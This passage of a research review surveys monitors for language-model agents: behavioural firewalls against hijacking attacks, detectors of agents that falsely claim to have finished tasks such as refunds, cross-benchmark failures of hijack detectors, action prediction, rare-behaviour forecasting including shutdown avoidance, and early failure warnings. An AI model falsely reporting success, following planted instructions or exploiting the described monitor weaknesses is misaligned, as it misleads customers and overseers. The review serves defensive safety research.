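With the best choice of language model, TraceAegis had an F1 of 0.97 for the clinic agent and 0.94 for an agent that handles purchase requests. The best LLM judge without such rules scored 0.87 and 0.85. For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 runs whose steps were in an abnormal order with each of the five language models tested, but between 64 and 130 of the 150 runs that had a familiar order and the wrong content. In a test at a technology company, it detected 132 of 140 deliberately altered runs of an agent that looks for security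 flaws in code. The researchers don't give a false-positive rate for that test.

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, a behavioural firewall that enforces the order of tools without a neural network. It compiles verified good runs into a finite automaton, a map of permitted moves in which each state consists of the current tool and the three before it. Praetor allows a call only if the same move occurred in the verified runs and the arguments are similar to earlier ones. Numbers must fall within a slightly widened version of the earlier range. Text must be close to earlier text, as measured by a small embedding network, the only neural part of the system. Sensitive arguments such as file paths must match an earlier value exactly. If the accounts agent tried to pay an invoice without asking for approval, Praetor would block the payment.

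Dang tested the firewall on three agents that followed fixed workflows for customer service, operating-system tasks and database administration. The firewall reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 79 per cent with no defence to 2.2 per cent. Aegis, an existing scanner that mostly checks calls one at a time, reduced it to 12.8 per cent. The firewall delays each call by about two milliseconds.

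It also made 2 of 100 legitimate customer-service tasks fail by blocking a necessary call, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere between 0.2 and 7 per cent. Building the automaton from 5,000 runs, ten times as many as before, reduced the failure rate to 0.2 per cent. When the automaton used only one earlier tool as context, it let through all of a set of attacks that began with normal steps. With three earlier tools it stopped them all, but with five the share of legitimate tasks that failed rose to 7.1 per cent. Forrest and colleagues described the same trade-off for system calls in 1996.

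The firewall suits agents that do one narrow job with a stable set of tools, as the invoice agent does. It suits open-ended work less well, because varied good runs produce a permissive map. Attacks succeeded 8.6 per cent of the time against a travel planner and 12.6 per cent against a research agent. The firewall also works less well after the agent changes. When Dang replaced a fifth of the tools, 24 per cent of legitimate tasks failed. Adding 350 sequences approved by a person reduced this to 3.8 per cent, but was estimated to take almost nine hours of an analyst's time.

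Some of this success may be due to the test data. Dang took the good runs from one benchmark and the attacks from another, so the two may differ in ways unrelated to the attacks. For the customer-service agent, 42 per cent of one type of data-theft attempt failed because the final tool never appeared in the good runs, and a list of permitted tools would have stopped those. For the operating-system agent, which has more tools, the figure was 15 per cent, so the order of calls accounted for most of the blocked attempts there.

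### Agents that falsely report success

An agent may tell a customer that it has processed a refund when the company's database contains no such refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. The study is valuable because the agents made these mistakes without anyone inserting a fault. It covers 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by agents from eight model families, in a benchmark that checks the final state of the database. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of those. Advani identified the claims by searching for typical phrases, and a human check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5 per cent.

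The detector passes TF-IDF word weights to a set of decision trees, which takes about a millisecond per run. On tasks absent from its training data, it achieved an area under the ROC curve (ROC area) of 0.83. A fine-tuned neural network with 184 million weights also achieved 0.83, and logistic regression achieved 0.85, so deep learning brought no benefit.

LLM judges did badly. Advani tried five models with five types of prompt, and the best combination reached a ROC area of 0.64. Showing the judges the benchmark's task specification didn't help. They seem to have relied on the agent's tone, because they rated runs that ended with a confident claim as more complete, whether or not the claim was true. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be harder to mislead.

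When each method flagged the 10 per cent of runs it ranked as most suspicious, the detector caught 72 per cent of false successes and the best judge caught 13 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the detector's advantage, because Advani measured the two figures on different sets of runs. The published recall and precision imply that about 7 per cent of the detector's test runs were false successes, so flagging 10 per cent of runs could have caught them all. In the judge's test the share was about 45 per cent, so flagging 10 per cent could have caught at most 22 per cent of them. The ROC areas, 0.83 for the detector and 0.64 for the judge, are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on the share of false successes. They still clearly favour the detector, though half of its alarms at the 10 per cent setting were false.

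Advani repeated the study with coding agents, which record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. A detector that read only the sequence of calls had a ROC area of 0.95, and the best judge had 0.54. But the test compared false successes only with failures that the agent reported, and included no runs that had actually succeeded, so it doesn't show that the detector could pick false successes out of ordinary work.

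Methods that look for unusual patterns of steps may have particular trouble with this kind of failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that an omission barely changes the shape of a run, because the text and tool use around it look ordinary. The word-based detector avoids this problem by learning from labelled examples, but what it learns is specific to one kind of business. Its ROC area was about 0.67 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. For logistic regression, 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business raised the area from 0.69 to 0.83.

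### The problem of synthetic anomalies

The tests differ in where the bad runs came from and in how much they reveal about performance elsewhere.

| Detector | Origin of the bad runs | Share of bad runs in the main test | Test on other data |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Trajectory Guard | GPT-5 inserted steps | 46% | Two outside collections without normal runs |
| TrajAD | Researchers inserted a fault and a model wrote the rest | 50% | One kind of task left out of training |
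| TraceAegis | Researchers altered requests or tool results | 50% | Altered runs at one company |
| Dang's firewall | Attacks from a security benchmark | Scored separately | Good and bad runs from different benchmarks |
| False-success detector | Agents' own mistakes | 7% | Airline to retail and the reverse |

Researchers create bad runs because real ones are scarce and someone has to read each one to label it. Synthetic faults are plentiful and already labelled, but inserting them can leave clues that real faults would not. In both examples Advani prints for Trajectory Guard, the bad run is two steps longer than the good one, so length alone could help a detector. In TrajBench, a language model wrote everything after the fault, so the style may change at exactly the step that TrajAD has to find. Neither paper measures how much such clues contribute to its detector's results.

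Synthetic faults also cover only the failures their designers thought of. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested its detector on four types of inserted failure, which it describes as a deliberately narrow subset of the 14 types that other researchers had found in more than 1,600 annotated runs.

*DataTrace* (2026) compares synthetic and natural faults on a related problem, in which agents have to find the cause of a fault in a data-processing system. Almost all the natural incidents involved mistaken logic that produced no error message, and none of their fault types appeared among the synthetic faults. The best of three models named the right cause first in 43 per cent of synthetic cases and 70 per cent of natural ones, so synthetic faults aren't always easier. The models ranked in the same order on both. This is weak evidence, because there were only ten natural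 incidents and three models, but it suggests that synthetic tests may be better for choosing between methods than for predicting how well a method will work.

The detector in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) gets round the shortage by training only on successful runs. This can delay detection when early signs of failure also appear in successful runs. In one of its published mistakes, the agent failed to find the right tool at step 1, but the detector gave a high score only at step 11, when the agent reported that it couldn't reach the log it needed. Agents in successful runs also sometimes say that no suitable tool is available before they find another way, so the early sign wasn't unusual enough to get a high score.

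### New tasks, tools and benchmarks

A detector can also score well by recognising the task. If runs on the same task appear in both the training and test data, the detector may learn which tools go with which task and label. Zavrak measured this effect on RAS-Eval. A neural network given only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments had an ROC area of 0.90 when the runs were split at random, but 0.64 when no task appeared in both sets. For a network given the contents of the calls, the area fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Even the lower figures may be too high, because all the attacked runs came from one language model and the normal runs from eight, so a detector could have learned to recognise the model.

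TrajBench may have a similar problem, because each bad run shares its opening steps with a good one and the main text of the TrajAD paper doesn't say whether the researchers kept such pairs on the same side of the split. In Zavrak's study, decision trees that used averaged embeddings reached 0.975 and the best neural network reached 0.917, which adds to the doubts about deep learning.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations, including those of Trajectory Guard, TrajAD, TraceAegis and Dang's firewall. Bad runs made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test data. Most companies would see a far smaller share, so the tests make precision look better than it would be in use. Six of the eleven included no test on a second benchmark.

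The researchers then ran such a test with their own detectors, training them on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic runs, and testing them on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of five commercial models. In the bad runs of both collections, an attacker hijacked the agent by planting instructions in material it read. None of the detectors did better than chance, with ROC areas between 0.47 and 0.52. One of them had reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. Abbasi and colleagues found that surface features, such as fixed phrases in the attacks, were enough to separate good runs from bad within each benchmark, but those features differ between benchmarks. They tested mostly simple detectors and one reconstruction of a published design, so the published systems might transfer better, but that would need to be tested.

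Unfamiliar tools cause part of the difficulty. The ranking of the detectors reversed when fewer than about half the tool calls in a test involved tools from the training data, so the best detector on familiar tools was a poor one for new tools. A network that identifies tools by name has not been trained to handle names that were missing from its training data. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely prevented the reversal.

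An LLM judge that wasn't trained on either benchmark did much better on AgentDojo, with a ROC area of 0.93. It reads the user's request and the agent's actions, and decides whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. The judges in the false-success study probably did so poorly because of the kind of failure they had to detect. A hijacked agent does something the user didn't ask for, which a reader can often see by comparing the request with the actions. But an agent that falsely reports a refund seems to be doing what the customer wanted, and the surest way to discover the failure is to check the database.

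## Can a neural network predict what an agent will do next?

Neural networks can often predict which tool an agent will call next, but they are much worse at predicting the exact arguments. Even a perfect predictor would make some errors, because language-model agents choose their actions partly at random. Research on the problem began with simpler agents that moved around a grid and had only five possible actions.

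### The Machine Theory of Mind network

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what others want, believe and intend. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict what artificial agents would do, using only their observed behaviour. They trained it on many different agents so that it could make good predictions about a new one from only a few of its runs.

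ToMnet has three parts. A character network f turns each of the agent's N past runs τ_j into a vector and adds the vectors up. A mental-state network g reads the current run up to the previous step. A prediction network then combines both results with the current state of the world, x_t, and gives every possible next action a probability:

e_char = Σ_j f(τ_j)

e_mental = g(current run up to step t−1, e_char)

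prediction = P(a_t | x_t, e_char, e_mental)

For the invoice agent, e_char might encode a habit of looking up every supplier twice, and e_mental might encode which supplier the agent is dealing with now. A baseline like DeepLog's describes one fixed set of habits, while ToMnet infers each agent's habits separately.

In the simplest experiment, each agent chose among its five actions (four directions and staying put) with fixed probabilities, whatever its surroundings. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, in which a small parameter α produces agents that nearly always do the same thing. Bayes' rule then gives the best possible prediction after N observed actions, n_a of which were action a:

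P(next action is a) = (n_a + α) / (N + 5α)

After one move to the left, the probability that the agent will go left again is 96 per cent if α = 0.01, but only 25 per cent if α = 3. ToMnet came close to these ideal values without being given the formula. It did worse on agents from a population with a different α from the one it had trained on, so even a good predictor depends on having trained on agents like those it has to predict.

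Later experiments used agents with goals. After seeing a single past run of an agent, ToMnet could infer whether it would cross the grid for a favourite object or settle for the nearest one. The researchers then trained 240 neural-network agents, used half to train ToMnet and tested it on the other half. Some agents were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet predicted them best when it had both the character and the mental-state networks. It also sorted the agents without memory into two groups the researchers hadn't known about, one that followed walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right.

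The best-known experiment adapts a test for young children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. In the grid version, an agent saw its favourite object but had to visit another square before collecting it. When it got there, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only two squares in each direction. A swap within view made it much less likely to turn back towards the object's old position, but a swap out of view didn't change its next move.

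ToMnet was given the whole grid, yet it predicted that the agent would act on its outdated information. It distinguished visible swaps from distant ones less sharply than the agents did, predicting that distant swaps would have some effect. The pattern was the same when its training data contained no swaps. The researchers therefore attribute the result to training on competent agents with a limited view, rather than to anything special in the network's design.

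These results come from small grids in which ToMnet had access to everything that happened. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites an objection by the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant learning this way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

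### From memory to intentions

ToMnet compresses an agent's whole history into one vector, which loses detail. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces ToMMY, a network that instead stores the individual steps of past runs in a memory. ToMMY picks out moments of the current run that resemble the present situation, searches the memory for similar past steps, and gives the closest matches the most weight. In one test, an agent picked up a ball of its favourite colour in the first room and then walked past other balls in later rooms. ToMMY identified the favourite colour more accurately than ToMnet, including when the current run had five rooms and the past runs had only three.

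Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use predictions to choose how to act. Their agent plays Overcooked, a cooking game for two, with partners it has never met. Its theory-of-mind network predicts intentions from a fixed list, such as picking up an onion, and leaves the exact movements aside. Before that, the researchers group the training partners by how well members of different pairs play together:

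s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)]

Here J is the expected team score, and A₁ and A₂ are the two players who trained together as pair A. A value near 1 means the pairs can swap players with little loss in score. The researchers train a specialist player for each group, and the agent chooses among the specialists based on what it infers about a new partner. This worked better than a single all-round player, and the advantage grew with the number of training partners.

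Intentions are easier to predict than exact actions, and predicting them may be enough for a monitor. But someone has to list the possible intentions in advance, and training requires correct labels. The game supplied these labels in Overcooked, but an accounts department has no such source.

### What changes with language-model agents

A language-model agent writes its actions as text, so it has a practically unlimited choice of payment messages or search queries. Researchers therefore often score the type of action and its arguments separately:

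accuracy(whole action) = accuracy(type) × accuracy(arguments, given the right type)

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) had language models predict the next action of a partner in a simulated environment. A Llama model with eight billion parameters predicted the type of action more accurately when it received information about the partner's state. But its accuracy on the action's arguments fell from 49.4 to 45.5 per cent, so the share of fully correct predictions rose only from 15.7 to 16.4 per cent.

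The agent's choice can also depend on anything in its context, which may run to hundreds of pages. A remark in an email the agent read fifty steps ago may determine what it does now, and a predictor that reads only the last few steps will miss that remark. The choice also depends on the agent's instructions and on its harness, the program that manages its history and planning. A predictor trained on an agent that sees only its last four steps may fail on an agent that uses the same model but sees all of its steps.

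An agent's actions also depend partly on chance, because a language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability and the software usually draws one at random. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured the effect by running six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, with tools that always returned the same result for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the sequences of tools called in two runs was 0.87. The overlap between the arguments passed to the tools was 0.69, or 0.52 when the task was deliberately vague. Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60 per cent did so within the first two steps.

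*GraphACM* (2026) points out that after that point the agent is responding to different situations, so the runs are no longer comparable step by step. The paper therefore compares actions only where two runs have reached equivalent states.

### The limit set by randomness

Suppose the invoice agent, having looked up a supplier, asks for approval with probability 0.6, calls a currency converter with probability 0.3 and pays immediately with probability 0.1. A predictor that knows these numbers exactly should always guess "ask for approval", and it will be wrong 40 per cent of the time. The highest possible accuracy is

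A_max = E[max_a π(a | h)]

where π(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes action a after history h, and E is the average over histories. An exact copy of the agent would do even worse if it drew its guess at random in the same way. It would match the agent's choice with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46 per cent. The limit is tighter for whole runs. If the best guess is right 90 per cent of the time at each of ten steps, and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right in only 35 per cent of runs.

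Predicting a distribution avoids this problem, because the predictor no longer has to commit to one action. If it assigns the probabilities q, its average surprise is

E[−log q(a)] = H(π) + KL(π ‖ q)

The entropy H(π) comes from the agent's randomness, and no predictor with the same information can reduce it. In the example it is about 0.90. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the predictor's error, which is zero when q equals π. A monitor for rare misconduct needs the distribution because the single best guess is never that the agent will pay without approval. The distribution predicts that this will happen in about 100 of 1,000 such cases.

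The limit also depends on what the predictor can see. An agent's written reasoning can make much of its seemingly random behaviour predictable. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SPORK*, tested this with Qwen3-32B, an open model that reasons in writing before it acts. Just after the model began to reason, they started a second copy and made it write a tool call immediately. Across five benchmarks, the copy chose the right tool in 75 to almost 100 per cent of cases. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, it got all the arguments right only 7.6 per cent of the time. That rose to 61 per cent when the copy could read the first 80 per cent of the reasoning, and to 97.5 per cent when it could read all of it. A monitor that can read all the reasoning could therefore predict the call almost perfectly, but only just before the agent makes it.

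On GAIA, the copy also gave the tool's name an average probability of 0.90 when its prediction was right and 0.46 when it was wrong, so a monitor could remove many of the wrong predictions by discarding those with low probability.

### One model predicting another

Bai and colleagues' system is meant to save time. If the prediction is right, the tool's result is ready when the agent asks for it. *Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the same aim and compares different predictors. Each predictor read the agent's run until just before the next tool call and had to predict that call exactly, including the tool and every argument. The tasks were to answer questions by searching and to serve airline and retail customers. The table gives the average percentage of exact matches for two agents, each with four billion weights.

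| Predictor | Agent: Qwen3-4B | Agent: Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Smallest model of the same family | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| Next smallest model | 18.6 | 22.3 |
| The agent's own model | 29.1 | 33.2 |
| The same, after training on examples | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning as well | 61.2 | 66.3 |

Training roughly doubled the accuracy with which the agent's own model predicted the agent's actions, without reducing its success at the tasks. But the same weights produced both the actions and the predictions, so the agent may also have become easier to predict. The smaller models were weaker in general and had no training on the agent's runs, so comparing them with the agent's own model is a poor test of whether an outside monitor could do as well.

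Exact matching is also stricter than many uses require. Two search queries with different wording may find the same page, although a single wrong digit in a bank account number matters. In Yagubyan's experiment, agents that varied their tool sequences more tended to fail more often, but variation in the arguments had no clear relation to success.

Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, compare whole distributions. For two agents i and j, they define

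K_ij = E_i[Σ_t KL(π_i(· | h_t) ‖ π_j(· | h_t))]

One measure of how agent j differs from agent i is the total extra surprise over a run when j's probabilities are used to predict i's actions. Measuring this directly requires running every agent. An indirect method has each model assign probabilities to the actions in a shared set of recorded runs, then calculates how far apart their probabilities are. For 28 pairs of models in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, these distances ranked the pairs in almost the same order as the direct measurements (rank correlation 0.95). The distances were typically 7.5 times too large, so they show which agents are alike but not how much surprise to expect.

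With 100 models and 500 recorded runs, the method could also predict the success rate of a model that had never played the game. Its predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.88, compared with 0.63 for predictions based on the model's size. On MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, size predicted success better than the method did. The method needs the probability of each recorded action, which a company that rents a closed model may be unable to get.

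One predictor may serve several similar agents. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) fitted short programs to how people and language models played a strategic game. For some leading models, a program fitted to one predicted the others' moves almost as well as it predicted that model's moves, but a program fitted to the open model GPT OSS 120B predicted other models poorly. Programs fitted to people predicted language models less accurately than programs fitted to those models, which is a reason to be careful with human intuition about what an agent will do.

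### Does a model know best what it will do?

A model might predict itself well because it has information about its own workings that no observer has. It might just work out its answer and report it, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls self-simulation. Or it might have learned from examples of its behaviour, which an outside model could do equally well. To rule out this last explanation, researchers train the model and a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour, then test whether the first model predicts itself better than the second predicts it.

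In an experiment by Binder and colleagues, summarised in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model could. Song and colleagues dispute the explanation. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they argue that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, and found that the outside model did as well as the model predicting itself.

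*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. A model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour, more so than explanations from outside models, even stronger ones. Most of these experiments concern single answers, so the results may not carry over to long runs with tools. If they do, the result from the two eight-billion-weight models is good news for monitoring, because an outside network trained on an agent's records could match the agent's own forecast, and nobody would have to trust the agent to give an honest one.

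### Forecasting rare behaviour at scale

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests, see no misconduct, and then release it to users who send a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the risk from the worst of those requests. Its method relies on the fact that a request answered safely in testing still has some probability p of producing a bad answer. This probability differs between requests, and the highest values matter most.

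The method converts each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of requests with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of this share falls roughly along a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one request in n exceeds, they set S = 1/n and solve for ψ:

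ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Converting back gives the probability, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose the line shows that one test request in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Every tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log p by two thirds. The forecast p for the worst request is about 0.2 per cent among 10,000 requests, 1.7 per cent among 100,000 and 6.5 per cent among a million, even though the test might well have shown no bad answers.

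Many small risks can also add up. The chance of at least one bad answer among n requests is

1 − Π_i (1 − p_i)

so 100,000 requests with a p of one in 100,000 each give a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the straight-line method.

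A second test is closer to the behaviour of agents. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each giving it a different job or personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of a bad choice with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the sample have made the bad choice the more likely one, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. Choosing an answer is still very different from carrying out the action over a run of forty steps.

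For most of the tests on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples per request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to reduce that number, drawing answers from a model steered towards harmful ones and then correcting for the steering. Jones and colleagues also forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and assumed that users would send the same mix of requests as the testers.

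Even when drawn from the same mix of requests as deployment, a small test can miss a rare and especially risky kind. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows this with models that must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 contained about three. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts gave no information about the attacks. The problem also arises with real users' prompts. For all eleven models tested, the method underestimated the highest probability of a reply beginning with an offensive word on prompts marked as toxic from a public chat collection.

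Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model itself until its highest scores follow the line. This cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in the password test, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. Such training can make a forecast accurate by making the model worse. In one run without a safeguard, the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5 while the forecast improved. The researchers' main method therefore blocks the part of each update that would raise a risk score. They have tried it only on models with up to eight billion weights and on small grid-world agents. It also requires risk scores for a large set of prompts during training, which forecasting from a small test was supposed to make unnecessary.

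## Can a monitor warn before an agent fails or does harm?

Monitors can warn of many task failures before the run ends, in some tests with more than half of the run left. The evidence that they can warn of wrongdoing is much weaker, because the main tests either define wrongdoing by the tools an agent uses or rely on plans that a language model wrote.

### Risk within a horizon

In PrefixGuard, the warning system by Huang and colleagues, the risk after step t is

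r_t = P(the run ends in failure within H more steps | the first t steps)

where H is the warning horizon. The monitor raises an alarm the first time r_t reaches the threshold. If H is infinite, r_t is the probability that the run will fail at all.

Training requires only the outcome of each run. For a run of T steps, the correct answer after step t is

p_t = 1 if the run failed and T − t ≤ H, and 0 otherwise

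Suppose the invoice agent gives up on a badly scanned page at step 20. With H = 3, the prefixes ending at steps 17 to 20 count as positive. Earlier ones count as negative, even if the agent opened the wrong file at step 6. With infinite H, all 20 prefixes are positive, including the one in which the agent has only read the email. Nobody has to find the mistake to assign these labels, but they are crude because they ignore where it happened.

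To measure how early the alarms come, Huang and colleagues calculate

lead = average over failed runs of (T − A) / T

where A is the step of the first alarm and a missed run counts as zero. A monitor that catches half of the failed runs, each with 40 per cent of the run left, has a lead of 20 per cent.

Earlier warnings usually mean lower recall or more false alarms, because good and bad runs look alike at the start. Suppose the risk in the failing invoice run rises to 0.4 at step 10 and 0.9 at step 18, and some good runs reach 0.5 along the way. A threshold of 0.3 gives a warning by step 10 but also flags those good runs. Raising it to 0.6 avoids those false alarms but delays the warning and misses failing runs whose risk never gets that high.

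If the company sets the false-positive rate, engineers can still choose the prediction horizon. A longer horizon trains the network to react to earlier signs, which gives more warning time. But it also means labelling many ordinary-looking prefixes as positive, which can lower recall.

### A network trained on outcomes

PrefixGuard starts from the 4,096 word weights for each step. A small network g sorts the step into one of 16 event types (32 for one benchmark). A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, then reads the types in order and updates the risk:

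a_t = softmax(g(e_t) / c)

h_t = GRU(a_t, h_{t−1})

r_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

Here e_t holds the word weights, a_t gives the probability of each event type, c controls how sharply the network chooses between types, and h_t is the running summary of the run. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Both networks train together to reduce

L = −(1/T) Σ_t [p_t log r_t + (1 − p_t) log(1 − r_t)]

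averaged over runs, along with a small extra term that keeps several event types in use. A language model works out how to divide the raw logs into fields such as tool, arguments and result. It does this once, before training, so the finished monitor doesn't need one.

Huang and colleagues used 62,227 recorded runs from four benchmarks: WebArena (tasks on websites), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (varied tasks with written guidance) and TerminalBench (command-line work). Between 34 and 78 per cent of the runs had failed. The researchers set each threshold by a conformal method, using a separate sample of successful runs. They aimed to flag at most 10 per cent of successful runs, and flagged between 7 and 13 per cent of those in the test set.

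Averaged over horizons, recall ranged from 56.1 per cent on WebArena to 93.0 per cent on τ²-Bench, and lead ranged from 15 to 39 per cent. The table gives the results, in per cent, for the shortest horizon and an infinite one. DeepLog and LogBERT score how unusual a run is, so they have no horizon.

| Benchmark | Recall, H = 3 | Lead, H = 3 | Recall, H = ∞ | Lead, H = ∞ | DeepLog lead | LogBERT lead |
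|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebArena | 51.4 | 3.5 | 65.7 | 40.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 99.7 | 16.5 | 87.8 | 55.3 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| SkillsBench | 74.1 | 5.9 | 69.6 | 56.0 | 7.9 | 11.5 |
| TerminalBench | 96.4 | 22.4 | 87.9 | 62.3 | 4.5 | 5.9 |

PrefixGuard's advantage in lead depends on the horizon, H. With H = 3 it had less lead than DeepLog and LogBERT on WebArena and SkillsBench, although it caught far more failures (on WebArena, 51 per cent against DeepLog's 18). The shorter lead is expected, because with H = 3 the network learns to react only to the last few steps. A lead of 3.5 per cent on WebArena, where runs average nine steps, is about a third of a step, which gives almost no warning.

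The best of the older methods was an LSTM that trained on the same outcomes but received only each tool's name and status. PrefixGuard's area under the precision-recall curve was 12 to 22 points higher, depending on the benchmark. Some of that gap may come from longer training, because PrefixGuard made 24 passes through the data and the LSTM made three.

An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also did much worse. The researchers showed it 200 prefixes per benchmark and asked how likely the run was to fail within three steps. Its areas were 0.45, 0.40, 0.08 and 0.11 in the order of the table, compared with 0.84, 0.70, 0.59 and 0.56 for PrefixGuard. On SkillsBench it did no better than random scoring. The comparison is rough, since on three of the benchmarks a sample of 200 would contain only about 14 to 17 positive prefixes. The judge was also given no examples to learn from, so it had little information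 about how long runs usually last, which matters a great deal for predicting failure within three steps. The researchers report only this area for the judge, so how early it can warn of a failure is unknown.

The event types slightly reduced accuracy. A GRU that read the word weights directly scored 0.4 to 2.4 points higher, averaged over horizons. An even simpler network, which averages the word weights of all steps so far and ignores their order, matched or beat PrefixGuard in 15 of the 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. Using the order of the steps helped mainly at short horizons, adding about 6 points at H = 3 on WebArena and SkillsBench. Most of the improvement over older detectors therefore seems to come from training on outcomes and reading the full text of the steps.

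### Explaining an alarm

Huang and colleagues keep the event types because they make a second, more readable model possible. They give each step its most probable type, so that a run becomes a string of types, and arrange the strings in a tree where runs with the same opening share a branch. Each node records how many prefixes end there (n) and what share of them are positive (q). The algorithm merges two nodes u and v if

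|q_u − q_v| ≤ √(½ log(2/η)) × (1/√n_u + 1/√n_v)

with η = 0.05, and if the nodes that follow them pass the same test. Two nodes with 100 prefixes each can merge if their shares differ by up to 27 percentage points. With 10,000 prefixes each, the limit is 2.7 points.

The resulting finite automaton has between 5 and 32 states on average, depending on the benchmark and horizon, and each state has its own risk of failure. It achieves about 91 per cent of the GRU's area under the precision-recall curve.

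In one example, two agents try to fix a customer's phone that can't send picture messages. Both diagnose the problem and restore the customer's data allowance. One then checks the network mode, changes it from 2G to a faster network and solves the problem, staying in a low-risk state. The other repeats repairs that don't help. At step 13 it enters a state with a risk of 0.965, and the monitor raises its first alarm. It returns to that state at step 19. A person can compare the two paths to see where they diverge and read the recorded actions to see why.

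The person still has to read that record, because the event types have no fixed meaning and different actions can share one. The automaton can also work poorly as an alarm by itself. It never raised an alarm on WebArena, because 11 to 46 per cent of the successful calibration runs passed through its riskiest state, and flagging that state would have exceeded the 10 per cent limit. Its explanations also vary with the random starting point of training. When an agent refused the same request six times, two versions of the automaton raised an alarm at the first step, while a third raised one only at the end.

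### How early is a run lost?

A warning can only come early if the run goes wrong early. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this directly for a coding agent that fixes bugs in real software. For a prefix h_t they define

V(h_t) = P(the agent succeeds | h_t)

The best possible forecast of eventual failure from the run so far alone is therefore 1 − V(h_t). If V(h_t) is 0.5, even a perfect monitor can't predict better than chance whether the run will fail.

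To estimate V, the researchers rebuilt the computer's state after a given step, restarted the agent from there 8 to 32 times, and counted how often its code passed the tests. They did this at many points in 47 failed runs, which took 15,576 restarts in total. They used only runs from tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, because a failed run on an impossible task has no turning point.

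The largest drop in V came early, at a median of 28 per cent of the way through the run. A median of six steps later, the run reached the point of no return, from which the researchers were 95 per cent confident that the chance of success was below 15 per cent. Runs averaged 61 steps, so there was usually plenty of time for a warning. In one run, a search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its successes fell from 9 in 32 restarts to none in 32.

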